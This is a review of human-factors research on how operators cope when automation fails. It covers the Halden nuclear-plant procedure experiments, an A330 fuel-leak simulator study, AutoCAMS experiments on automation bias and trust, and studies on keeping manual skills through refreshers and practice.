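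In AutoCAMS the plant fails on every trial, and researchers call performance routine if the aid is working. By that standard, the Halden crews' handling of the valve was also routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment's result under routine performance in a 2018 table, with no entry under return-to-manual performance. In the 2019 article they treated it as performance after a failure and stated that they had no measure of routine performance. If the earlier label is right, the experiment casts doubt on the lumberjack effect's prediction that more automation improves routine performance, because more automation brought no measurable benefit.

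Neither label fits perfectly. The AutoCAMS aids were meant to diagnose faults, whereas the procedure system was meant to run a test, which it could not do with the valve stuck.

The two researchers defended their wider use of the term in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they argued that some definitions of automation failure are too narrow and others too broad. They used aviation accidents and incidents to show what a narrow definition leaves out. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, flight-control software worked as its designers intended but acted on false sensor readings. A pilot struggling with that aircraft would probably still say the automation had failed.

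*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes four groups of failures. Elementary failures lie in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Systemic failures arise from the automation's connections with everything around it. A sensor may feed it bad data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or an active system may hide a broken component by compensating for it. Interaction breakdowns come from poor design of the work that people and automation share, for instance when the automation changes mode without making this clear. The fourth group covers human and organizational problems, such as inadequate training.

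A wider definition of automation failure is a useful corrective to laboratory research, in which the aid usually just misses something or disappears for no apparent reason. Even some critics of the Halden study accept that a stuck valve is a realistic kind of automation failure. But the crews never had to work without an aid they had been relying on, so the objection to the study still holds for return-to-manual performance. The experiment is evidence about how crews deal with a plant fault that their aid was not built to handle.

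### Routine performance, awareness and the crews' opinions

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the lumberjack effect is a trade-off, so nobody can test it without measuring routine performance. This is only partly right. An experiment that doesn't measure routine performance can still test whether more automation makes performance worse after a failure, but it can't show that automation improves routine performance without that harm.

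Another experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed measured both routine performance and performance after a failure. The French power company EDF ran it in 2002, also with computerized procedures. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < .014, and the experiment found no effect of the degree of automation on performance after a failure, awareness or workload. However, the degrees of freedom suggest that there were only about six participants. Most were engineers without an operator's licence, and they worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real harmful effect of automation.

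The most convincing remaining objection is to the awareness measure. An operator can know that the position of a relief valve matters a great deal without knowing whether the valve is open or closed (an example adapted from Wickens and colleagues). Ratings of importance partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which licensed operators already have. The operators also gave their ratings at the end, by which time they might have worked out what had been happening an hour earlier.

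The Halden researchers avoided freezing the simulation to question the crew because this disrupts realistic work. They had earlier tried tracking whether operators looked at the displays that mattered, and in two studies this agreed moderately well with a conventional test that used freezes (correlations of about .5 in size). But analysing eye movements by hand took too long, so they developed the importance ratings as a quicker way to capture something similar. The correlations therefore support the eye-tracking measure more than the ratings that replaced it. The researchers' complaint of a double standard was better justified, since the meta-analysis had itself relied partly on indirect measures of awareness.

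The operators' opinions are harder to weigh. Wickens and colleagues considered them the results most relevant to the question, and thought it odd to collect them and then set them aside. The other side replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what people do, not how they feel. Operators might also have disliked the automation because it was new to them. Both points are fair, but the operators were experts describing problems in their own field, and the result for cooperation was the clearest in the study. Perhaps the crews kept up their performance by working harder, although their workload ratings don't show this. At the least, the opinions are hard to reconcile with the claim that the study offered no support for the lumberjack effect.

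### Too few crews to rule out an effect

The last objection was that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions, which would be a very large effect. The four versions of the scenario also differed in difficulty, which added noise.

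*The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, includes a reanalysis that adds data from two more scenarios in the same series. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and they put the statistical power at .94. This weakens the objection considerably. But power depends on the assumed effect size, so a test with a 94% chance of detecting one effect may have a poor chance of detecting a smaller one that still matters in an emergency. A confidence interval in seconds would be more useful, because it would show how long a delay the data can rule out.

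Another problem, which more data of the same kind can't solve, is that every crew met a stuck relief valve in all four sessions and so had reason to expect one after the first. Some crews never found the block valve and others were slow to use it again, so they did not simply learn the answer. But the failure could be a real surprise to each crew only once. With eight crews and four conditions, that is an average of two surprised crews per condition.

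The other studies of professionals that Jamieson and Skraaning count against the lumberjack effect had small samples. In an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, six military personnel controlling unmanned aircraft responded more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (p = .16). In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable (p = .14). Recording these results as "no effect" hides that both lean towards the lumberjack effect.

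There is also some contrary evidence from a 2009 experiment at Halden, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the performance data, logs and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the process, and narrowed the candidates to 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm to performance was absent. The search covered only highly automated operation, so it can't show whether the operators would have done better with less automation.

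*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) compared three levels of automation in rail signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. However, disrupted train traffic, like a stuck valve, is a problem in the system people are controlling, and they still have their aid.

### A fuel leak behind failed automation

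An Airbus A330 normally moves fuel between its tanks automatically, with almost no help from the crew. At the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, tested crews with failures of both the aircraft and its automation in the same flight, a combination the Halden crews never faced.

Twenty working A330 pilots, who knew only that they were taking part in an "observation study", formed ten two-person crews. Each crew took over a simulated flight from Europe to the Caribbean about two-thirds of the way through the cruise. One of the two fuel management computers was already out of service, which the rules allow. The crew then lost automatic fuel management altogether, while fuel was leaking at 1.5 kilograms per second.

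The pilots had to realize that their main problem was a fuel leak, not the loss of the automation. One way to detect a leak is to compare the fuel the engines have burned with the drop in the amount left in the tanks. If the engines burn 1,000 kilograms in ten minutes and the amount in the tanks drops by 1,900, the other 900 kilograms have leaked. But a crew that has just lost its fuel computers may suspect that the readings are wrong instead. Even after detecting a leak, the crew has to work out which of many tanks and pipes is leaking.

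A real precedent is Air Transat Flight 236, an A330 that leaked fuel, ran out over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided to a landing in the Azores. Mohrmann and colleagues list it among the accidents that prompted their work.

The simulation ended after 50 to 75 minutes, once a crew had finished its diagnosis and announced where it would divert. The researchers then used the crew's stated plan and Airbus performance data to calculate how the rest of the flight would have gone. They scored each crew from the moment it had enough information to decide to divert, except when scoring fuel on arrival.

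| Measure | Best crew | Middle of the ten | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on arrival | 4,471 kg | 3,171 kg | −500 kg |
| Share of the fuel that could leak that did leak | 41% | 65.5% | 94% |
| Fuel burned per nautical mile | 7.6 kg | 10.6 kg | 13.7 kg |
| Extra distance beyond the shortest diversion | 6% | 33% | 49% |

The crew at −500 kilograms would have run out of fuel before reaching the runway. Two others would have arrived with 410 and 512 kilograms. At the rates of fuel use in the table, 410 kilograms is enough for roughly 30 to 54 nautical miles, so one missed approach could have been fatal. All of these pilots held the same qualification for the aircraft.

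Mohrmann and colleagues used notes, recordings and interviews to try to explain the differences. Crews that performed worse waited for further warnings, reset systems repeatedly, or expected the failed automation to keep helping them. Some trusted a checklist to solve the problem without considering whether it suited their situation. In better crews, members checked each other's actions and understood how fuel systems generally work, which helped them choose among the checklists. Distrust could also do harm, because a crew that always blames the computer may dismiss an accurate reading of falling fuel.

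These explanations are plausible, but the method can't establish them. The researchers ranked the ten crews on each measure, compared each crew's behaviour with that of the crew ranked just below it, and inferred that the differences had caused the better result. With dozens of observations and only ten crews, some behaviours will match the ranking by chance. The researchers sensibly classified the behaviour without consulting the performance scores, but the observer had sat in the cockpit and seen how each flight went. Their questionnaire on attitudes to automation did not predict performance.

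The experiment also had no comparison group. Every crew had the same automation and lost it in the same way, so the results don't show that automation caused the poor performances. The crew that ran out of fuel might have done as badly in an older aircraft in which pilots manage the tanks by hand. If automation was the cause, the most likely reason is that the pilots had never had much practice with this fuel system. They would then resemble Bainbridge's later generation of operators, even though they were experienced at flying.

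### Designing a decisive test

The A330 experiment shows, as student experiments cannot, that experienced professionals can fail badly when automation and equipment break down together, even if they hold a licence for the aircraft. The Halden work shows that more automated procedures do not necessarily make a plant fault harder to handle. Neither study shows whether professionals recover worse after losing a more automated aid than after losing a less automated one.

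To find out, researchers would have to assign crews at random to different degrees of automation, with one group working manually throughout. The aid itself would have to fail, preferably just before a plant fault, and researchers would need to measure performance before and after it failed. When it fails, they should also ask crews about the plant's current state. Crews would need long experience with their assigned system, because a few hours in a simulator are unlikely to erode skills that took years to build.

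Such a test would need many operators. A crew can be surprised only once, so the fairest comparison is between different crews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two groups (0.8 standard deviations), a study would need about 26 crews in each group, or 156 licensed operators in total if each crew has three. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

Testing operators one at a time would cut that number by two-thirds. Skraaning described a compact laboratory at Halden that does this, using a simulator of a small modular reactor. Its scenarios include automation that hides plant faults or continues its task without detecting them. But an operator working alone has no colleague to question a diagnosis, and cross-checking was one of the habits that seemed to help the A330 crews.

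## Missing advice, wrong advice and earlier experience with the aid

The A330 crews knew that they had lost automatic fuel management, but an operator whose aid misdiagnoses a fault gets no such notice, because the aid looks the same as when it is right. People misdiagnose far more faults when an aid gives wrong advice than when it gives none. Those who have already seen the aid make a mistake check it more and are less likely to follow wrong advice. It is much less clear whether they also manage faults better without the aid, because the main experiment on earlier experience ended before anyone had to work without it.

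### No advice compared with wrong advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared missing advice with wrong advice in a simulation of environmental process control. Two groups first dealt with several faults using an aid that was correct each time. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving one group no advice and the other wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid.

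While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. All three measures worsened when it failed. Missing advice made diagnosis slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Each person experienced only one kind of failure and did not expect it. In earlier comparisons, missing and wrong advice had also differed in how much people expected them.

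Wickens and colleagues attributed the slower diagnosis after missing advice to complacency, which means watching or checking automation too little because it usually works. But anyone who stops getting correct diagnoses from an aid has more work to do, however alert they are. A control group without the aid helps show how long that work takes, but its members also had more practice diagnosing faults by hand, so any advantage they had could come from alertness or practice.

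When advice is missing, operators can also see at once that they need to work manually, but when it is wrong, they have to notice the error before they look for the real fault. In AutoCAMS, an operator who accepts wrong advice loses the 60 seconds that the wrong repair takes.

Suppose an operator needs 45 seconds to find a fault without the aid. Checking a wrong diagnosis from the aid takes 20 seconds, and finding the fault then takes only another 35, because the check has already ruled out one cause.

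| What happens (invented numbers) | Correct repair ordered | Repair finished |
|---|---|---|
| The aid gives no advice | second 45 | second 105 |
| The operator checks wrong advice and rejects it | second 55 | second 115 |
| The operator accepts wrong advice at second 5 | second 110 | second 170 |

The operator is equally good at diagnosis in every row. In the bottom row, the operator takes longer to identify the fault only because they start looking for it a minute late. Someone who looked only at the fault identification times might mistake this delay for a large loss of skill.

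Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, built this difference into software that predicts how astronauts will cope with failed automation. The software applies an extra penalty when nothing alerts the astronaut to the failure, such as when a display keeps showing bad data after its sensor breaks instead of going blank. The researchers based the penalty partly on the 2015 experiment. However, the penalty lengthens the predicted time for a task, while wrong advice in that experiment mainly affected accuracy.

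Wickens and colleagues recommended that aids indicate when they are less confident. Some unannounced failures would then become announced ones, since operators would know to check the readings when a diagnosis is marked as doubtful. This works only if the aid can detect its own uncertainty. An aid that gets false data from a broken sensor may be wrong and still show high confidence.

### Trust and checking after an early mistake

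In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 engineering students used action implementation support in AutoCAMS. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the preparation in more detail. The students spent about four hours learning to identify and manage seven faults by hand. On another day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed went on to the experiment. The researchers then introduced the aid and, as in their first experiment, warned the students that it could be wrong.

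The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of them, this came after five correct diagnoses in one 30-minute block, and for the other half after 20 correct diagnoses in four blocks. Within each half, the aid had also misdiagnosed the first fault for 22 students and had made no earlier errors for the other 22. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

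| Correct diagnoses before the final mistake | Followed the final wrong diagnosis: no earlier mistake | Followed the final wrong diagnosis: earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier mistake, 9 made a commission error, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The researchers' chi-squared test gave p < .03. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with so few errors, gives p ≈ .049. The protective effect is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

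The researchers had expected experience to work through two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis from the aid should raise trust, which leads people to check less. If nothing then goes wrong, they have a reason to check even less. A mistake by the aid should lower trust and lead people to check more, and they expected one mistake to have a much stronger effect than one correct diagnosis.

The trust ratings fit this account. The researchers compared the two groups that worked for four blocks, using a 10-point trust question hidden among 17 others. Trust rose over the first three blocks among students whose aid had always been right, then fell sharply after the final mistake, to slightly below where it had started. Students who saw a mistake at the beginning lost trust at once. Their ratings were still low after five correct diagnoses and recovered slowly after that, but never reached the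 other group's level. The final mistake lowered their trust again, but by less than the first one.

Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single early mistake. This figure is rough because students rated their trust only before each block and at the end of the session, so the last rating before the final mistake came after 15 correct diagnoses.

Students who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not (F(1, 42) = 6.82, p < .02). This difference in checking lasted for all four blocks, even as trust recovered. An employer who asked operators how much they trusted an aid could therefore easily misjudge how carefully they checked it. The more careful students did not take significantly longer to confirm or reject a diagnosis.

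The evidence for the loop that builds complacency is weaker. Checking did not decline significantly over the four blocks in either group. Commission errors were no more common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, and they were less common among students who had seen no earlier mistake. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, particularly in people who have just passed a test and received a warning.

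The difference in checking also looks too small to explain the difference in errors. If a diagnosis takes about three readings to confirm, 5.4 percentage points is about one extra skipped reading in every six faults. Perhaps a few students skipped many readings while the rest skipped almost none. Seeing a mistake may also have made students pay more attention to the readings they opened, which a count of mouse clicks would not show.

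### Why people accept a wrong diagnosis

The simulation stopped once a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The researchers compared the student's account of the readings with the record of mouse clicks, which let them sort the 11 commission errors by cause.

Six of the 11 students had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although he had looked at both. Only one student followed the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he could not give a clear reason.

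Manzey and colleagues took the four cases as support for "looking-but-not-seeing", the explanation they had proposed after their first experiment. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked, so the questions were not too hard to answer.

But a student who notices a contradiction has a good reason to remember it, and the students who accepted the diagnosis answered the questionnaire after they had made up their minds. The three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may never have taken in the number, or they may have read it and later remembered what the diagnosis implied it should have been. The questionnaire can't distinguish inattention from a memory distorted by the aid's answer, and four people are too few to show how common either is.

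The causes call for different remedies. Requiring operators to open every necessary reading before confirming a diagnosis would help those who skip checks, but it would do little for those who open a reading without taking it in. Asking operators to enter the value, or to predict it before opening the display, might work better, though it would slow every repair. Operators who see that a reading contradicts the aid's diagnosis and still trust the aid need a better idea of when it goes wrong.

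### Training with an aid that fails

If one early mistake makes people more careful, trainers could arrange for the aid to make mistakes before anyone depends on it. The Berlin laboratory tried this with AutoCAMS in two studies.

In the earlier study, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, some participants practised with an aid that gave occasional false diagnoses, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault. They seemed to have learned that the aid's diagnoses could be wrong, but not that it could miss a fault.

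Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite case. Their analysis covered 23 engineering students, all of whom knew that the aid might fail. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter then told them how well they had done, so nobody in the first group could overlook the misses. In the test, the aid handled most of the 14 faults correctly but missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

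| | Practised with missed faults | Only told that the aid might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no fault was present | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 2 of 11 students in one group and 8 of 10 in the other. Even with such small groups, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference had almost disappeared by the second miss, because the students who had only been told about failures had by then experienced one.

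Practising with misses did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. On the 14th fault, 74% of students followed the aid's misdiagnosis, and the rate was about the same in both groups. By then the aid had missed two faults for everyone, which weakens the comparison. The checking figures are better evidence because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid missed any in the test. They show no sign that students who had practised with misses were warier of the diagnoses.

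Students who had checked more before the misdiagnosis were less likely to accept it. Those who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. About a fifth of the students who accepted it had opened every reading they needed, so in this experiment skipping checks was a much more common cause of the error than checking inattentively.

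A later experiment with 45 people had similar results after a longer gap. They trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was always right, one that sometimes misdiagnosed faults or one that sometimes missed them. A week later, those whose aid had missed faults relied heavily on wrong diagnoses. Misdiagnoses led to many more errors than misses did, whichever aid people had trained with. By then the differences in trust that training had produced were disappearing.

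It is reasonable for people to lose confidence only in the function that has failed. If an aid's alarm depends on one sensor and its diagnosis on separate software, a missed alarm gives little reason to doubt the diagnoses. But this selective loss of confidence makes training harder, because trainers have to demonstrate each kind of failure and can only include those they have thought of. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommended that training cover every function of an aid.

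Warnings and instructions are easier to provide than staged failures, but they seem to help less. All the students in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues had heard that the aid could be wrong, yet a fifth of those who had not seen it fail still followed the wrong diagnosis. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) varied their instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. The aid's first failure significantly impaired both diagnosis and fault management, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

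The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on an aid's advice. Manzey co-wrote that review and also worked on the experiment in which an early mistake by the aid cut commission errors from nine to two. The two conclusions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students who had seen the aid fail still followed its next mistake. Where one wrong repair could destroy a reactor, a lower average error rate would offer little reassurance.

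### Detecting the mistake and managing the fault

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues measured whether students noticed the aid's mistake, but not whether those who rejected the diagnosis could then find the real fault and keep the system in range during the repair. The simulation stopped at the moment of decision, which was a sensible way to test what students had seen while it was fresh in their minds.

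An early mistake might improve that work too. Students who check more get more practice at reading the system, and they know more about its current state when they reject a diagnosis. But the aid controlled the system for all of them after each correct diagnosis, so extra checking would not have kept them in practice at manual control. To find out, researchers would need to let the simulation continue and measure both out-of-target error and the time from rejecting the diagnosis to ordering the right repair.

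Clegg and colleagues measured both diagnosis and manual control in their time-of-day experiment, which followed the method of the 2015 comparison of missing and wrong advice. The 49 participants had an aid that was correct in the first two blocks and gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong management steps in the third. They had no aid in the fourth.

| | Aid correct | Aid wrong | Aid unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
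| Average share of repair orders that were correct | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Average time out of range | 84.9 s | 177.4 s | 130.2 s |

Participants started investigating the fault in the life-support system about seven seconds after the alarm, with no reliable difference between the three situations. Wrong advice caused problems only after they had noticed the fault.

The 17% is very low even for people who follow wrong advice at first. Anyone who ordered the repair the aid recommended and then the right one would score 50%, since one of the two orders was correct. Many participants must have ordered several wrong repairs or never found the fault.

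The time out of range shows that wrong advice harmed control as well as diagnosis, but it does not measure control skill alone. A participant who turned the oxygen flow the wrong way on the aid's recommendation may have been able to control the flow without that advice. Misdiagnosis also prolonged the fault, which added to the time out of range.

The fixed order of the failures may make missing advice look less harmful than it would have been as a first failure. Participants also had less time to perform badly without advice, because that fault began four minutes before the end of its block, while the fault with wrong advice began five minutes before the end. The time counted as out of range could therefore reach at most 240 seconds without advice and 300 seconds with wrong advice. In the 2015 experiment, separate groups experienced each failure, so order could not have caused the difference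 in accuracy.

More checking did not help participants avoid the wrong diagnosis. Those in the 5 a.m. session took more diagnostic steps when the aid was wrong than when it had been right, and those in the 5 p.m. session did not, but diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the sessions. In the Berlin sleep-loss experiment, by contrast, students checked more at night and almost all rejected the wrong diagnosis.

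Training may explain much of the contrast. The Berlin students had spent hours finding faults by hand. Participants in the time-of-day experiment had a 30- to 40-minute presentation and five minutes of practice with a single fault, which the aid diagnosed correctly. The aid was also right about every fault in the first two blocks. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, participants could open the readings that contradicted it, but they had little experience interpreting them. They may also have had difficulty in the fourth block because they had never learned to manage a fault alone, rather than because they had lost the skill while using the aid.

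## Manual practice and the retention of fault-management skill

The participants in the time-of-day experiment had little skill to lose. To measure how long fault-management skill lasts, researchers have to train people thoroughly, stop their practice and test them again much later.

### Eight months without practice

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 students and staff at the University of Hull on CAMS, an earlier version of the AutoCAMS life-support simulation. The training took about six hours over five sessions. Participants then managed faults in a one-hour test. Eight months later, 17 of them took the same test again without having practised in between. Some of the others had left the university.

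In this experiment, automatic controllers kept cabin conditions in range while everything worked, but participants had no diagnostic aid and had to find and manage every fault themselves. The results therefore show the effects of disuse, which may differ from the effects of using an aid. Someone with an aid still sees faults and reads diagnoses, which could maintain their knowledge or get them used to accepting the aid's answers.

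The test included faults that people had practised, similar new faults, and control panel failures. In a control panel failure, the normal controls for one variable stopped working and no repair was possible, so the operator had to find an indirect solution. For example, if the cooler and its controls both failed, the operator could lower the temperature by letting liquid nitrogen into the cabin.

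| Measure | First test | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of range, practised faults | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Time out of range, new faults | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Time out of range, control panel failures | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| First diagnosis wrong | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Fault identification time | 101 s | 122 s |
| Tank readings that people forgot to record | 10.9% | 14.9% |

Control of the system improved overall, mostly during the control panel failures. It got worse only for the practised faults. That decline was statistically significant but small in practical terms, at 0.9% of a seven-and-a-half-minute fault, or about four seconds. Diagnosis became slower, but the increases in wrong diagnoses and forgotten tank readings were not significant.

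Participants handled control panel failures better after eight months without practice, probably because of an interview after the first test. In it, the researchers asked them to show and explain how they would deal with these failures. The researchers tried not to reveal the solutions, but participants may have realized that solutions existed and kept thinking about them. At the second test, they took manual control actions nearly twice as often. They had also practiced for two more hours after the first test, which was only the opening hour of a three-hour session. Sauer and colleagues doubted that this mattered, because performance had not improved during those two hours.

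With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The researchers put the statistical power of their analyses between 0.12 and 0.52, so even the most powerful analysis had only about an even chance of detecting the effect it tested for. They also argued that most of the observed effects were small, but a sample of this size does not rule out larger true effects, and a rise in wrong diagnoses from 13% to 18% could matter in a real plant.

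The second test was also easier than a real failure. It began with three minutes of warm-up and a reminder of the tasks, and participants could consult a written fault-finding guide throughout. An operator whose aid stops working during a fault might have the guide but would not get the warm-up.

### Training by procedure or by understanding

Sauer and colleagues trained one group of participants to follow the steps in the fault-finding guide, and the instructor avoided explaining how the subsystems affected one another. The other group learned how the subsystems interacted and practised predicting the symptoms of each fault.

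The slowdown in diagnosis occurred almost entirely in the group that had learned procedures. Its average fault identification time rose from 92 to 131 seconds, while the other group's rose only from 109 to 113 seconds. The difference between these changes was significant (F(1, 15) = 4.83, p < .05). Since the procedure group did not become significantly less accurate, its members may have spent the extra time looking up steps they had forgotten, but the researchers could not check this because they did not record how often people used the guide.

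Understanding the system did not clearly help people control it. The group trained to understand the system knew more about how to handle control panel failures, scoring 2.6 out of 6 against 0.7 at the first test and 3.3 against 1.8 at the second. But it kept the variables in range only slightly better, and the difference was not significant. Its members sometimes switched more subsystems to manual control than they could manage, or intervened when they didn't need to. Sauer and colleagues suspected that overconfidence was the reason but had not measured it.

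The two groups' strategies became more alike over the eight months. At the first test, the group trained in understanding intervened 0.59 times per minute and the procedure group 0.25 times. At the second test, both intervened about 0.8 times. During the hardest faults, participants also concentrated more on the main control task relative to responding to alarms, as Hockey's compensatory control model predicts. Their good control scores therefore reflect how they divided their attention as well as what they remembered.

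### Refreshers for a start-up procedure

People can lose a skill much faster when it requires them to carry out a long sequence quickly from memory. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), engineering students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They had to perform 13 steps in the right order and at the right moment. For instance, they could open one valve only after a tank held more than 200 litres.

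The researchers ran three experiments, each with 80 students and a different version of the task. In the simplest version, the sequence was always the same and students had 180 seconds to complete it. In another, extra steps at the end depended on which of two temperature conditions occurred. In the third, students also had to watch a tank and carry out a second short sequence while starting the plant.

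Students learned the task in a two-hour session. A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group started the plant four times with the manual in front of them.
- The skill test group started it once without the manual, after reading that a town's water supply depended on them.
- The symbolic rehearsal group did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence, without running the plant.

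The fourth group had no refresher. All groups started the plant without help in the third week, although one passage in the paper puts this test two weeks after the refresher instead of one. The table gives the average amount of gas produced in the final test and the share of possible mistakes that students made.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps that depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
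|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the manual | 207 l, 26% | 106 l, 35% | 294 l, 35% |
| Skill test | 135 l, 39% | 160 l, 60% | 159 l, 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 113 l, 42% | 1 l, 60% | 157 l, 43% |
| None | 83 l, 53% | 19 l, 67% | 44 l, 64% |

Without a refresher, students lost most of their ability to run the plant. At the end of training, the groups in the bottom row had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres. The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the training score was each student's best of four attempts and the final score came from a single first attempt. But this difference cannot fully explain a fall from 490 litres to 44.

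Taken together, the refreshers led to significantly higher production for the fixed sequence (p = .029) and the two simultaneous sequences (p < .001), but not for the steps that depended on conditions (p = .074). The practice group made the fewest mistakes in all three experiments. Its advantage over the skill test group was significant for mistakes in one experiment and for production in another.

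Frank and Kluge had expected practice to do better than a test, although research on learning from texts often finds the reverse. Recalling something can strengthen memory of it more than studying it again, which is called the testing effect. But in their study, the practice group ran the procedure four times and could look up every step, whereas the skill test group ran it once without a manual. The results can help a trainer decide how to spend half an hour, but they don't show whether recall is less effective than reading when people get the same number of attempts and then see the right answer.

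People can also remember a procedure after their ability to perform it has declined. In two earlier experiments from the same laboratory, with 68 people each, refreshers in which people ran the procedure preserved the skill. Symbolic rehearsal and a written test preserved knowledge of the procedure, but performance still declined moderately. A plant that tests its operators only in writing could therefore pass people who can no longer start it up.

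Studies of people at work and in training also suggest that short refreshers are worthwhile. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergency procedures in virtual reality. A review of 58 studies, summarized by Ruhr University Bochum, concluded that even minor refreshers have an effect and that feedback during initial training helps people retain complex skills.

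In the start-up experiments, all the students who had a refresher had it one week after training. The experiments compared kinds of refresher, so they can't show whether waiting two weeks or a month would have been soon enough.

### Alternating between an aid and manual work

An employer could also keep people in practice by occasionally switching the aid off during ordinary work. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) tested this in a flight-planning experiment at Iowa State University.

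The students calculated headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel. One problem gave a course of 300 degrees, an airspeed of 165 knots and a 38-knot wind from 240 degrees. To stay on course, the aircraft has to point about 11.5 degrees into the wind, on a heading of 288.5 degrees, which gives a ground speed of about 143 knots. When working by hand, the students used an E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots. The aid was a tablet version of the E6-B, with instructions on where to enter each number.

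The students trained until they got every question right on a practice test. They then attended five sessions, two weeks apart, and answered six questions in each. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished. Eighteen of these were in the group that always worked by hand, 12 in the group that alternated, and 16 in the group that used the aid for the three middle sessions.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Week 9 |
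|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (aid) | 45% | 95% (aid) | 47% |
| Aid in between | 78% | 95% (aid) | 97% (aid) | 97% (aid) | 37% |

Scores fell by 40 percentage points in the group that used the aid in between and by 20 points in the group that always worked by hand, a significant difference (p = .045). Volz concluded that using the aid did not maintain the manual skill and that people need to practise the manual method itself.

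The evidence that the aid caused an extra loss is weaker than this comparison suggests. The final scores of 37% and 50% did not differ significantly, and the 13-point gap is less than one question out of six. Among the students who finished, the group that used the aid had also started higher, averaging 77% in week 1 compared with 70% for the manual group. That initial difference accounts for about a third of the extra decline.

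Much of the forgetting had nothing to do with the aid, since the manual group dropped 20 points in its first two weeks. Its score then stayed about the same for six weeks. The students never found out which answers were wrong, so they may have repeated the same mistakes. Pilots, by contrast, would notice some of their errors when they tried to use the plan. AutoCAMS also gives feedback, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair.

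The groups first returned to manual work after different gaps, scoring 53% after two weeks, 45% after four and 37% after eight. This looks like ordinary forgetting, and the time since people last used the slide rule could explain the whole decline. A fourth group that did no flight planning for eight weeks would have shown whether using the aid helped retention, harmed it or made no difference.

The experiment had 12 people, too few to settle whether alternating helped. The alternating group finished at 47%, close to the manual group. But its students who completed the experiment had started at 83%, so they declined by 36 points, almost as much as the group that used the aid in between.

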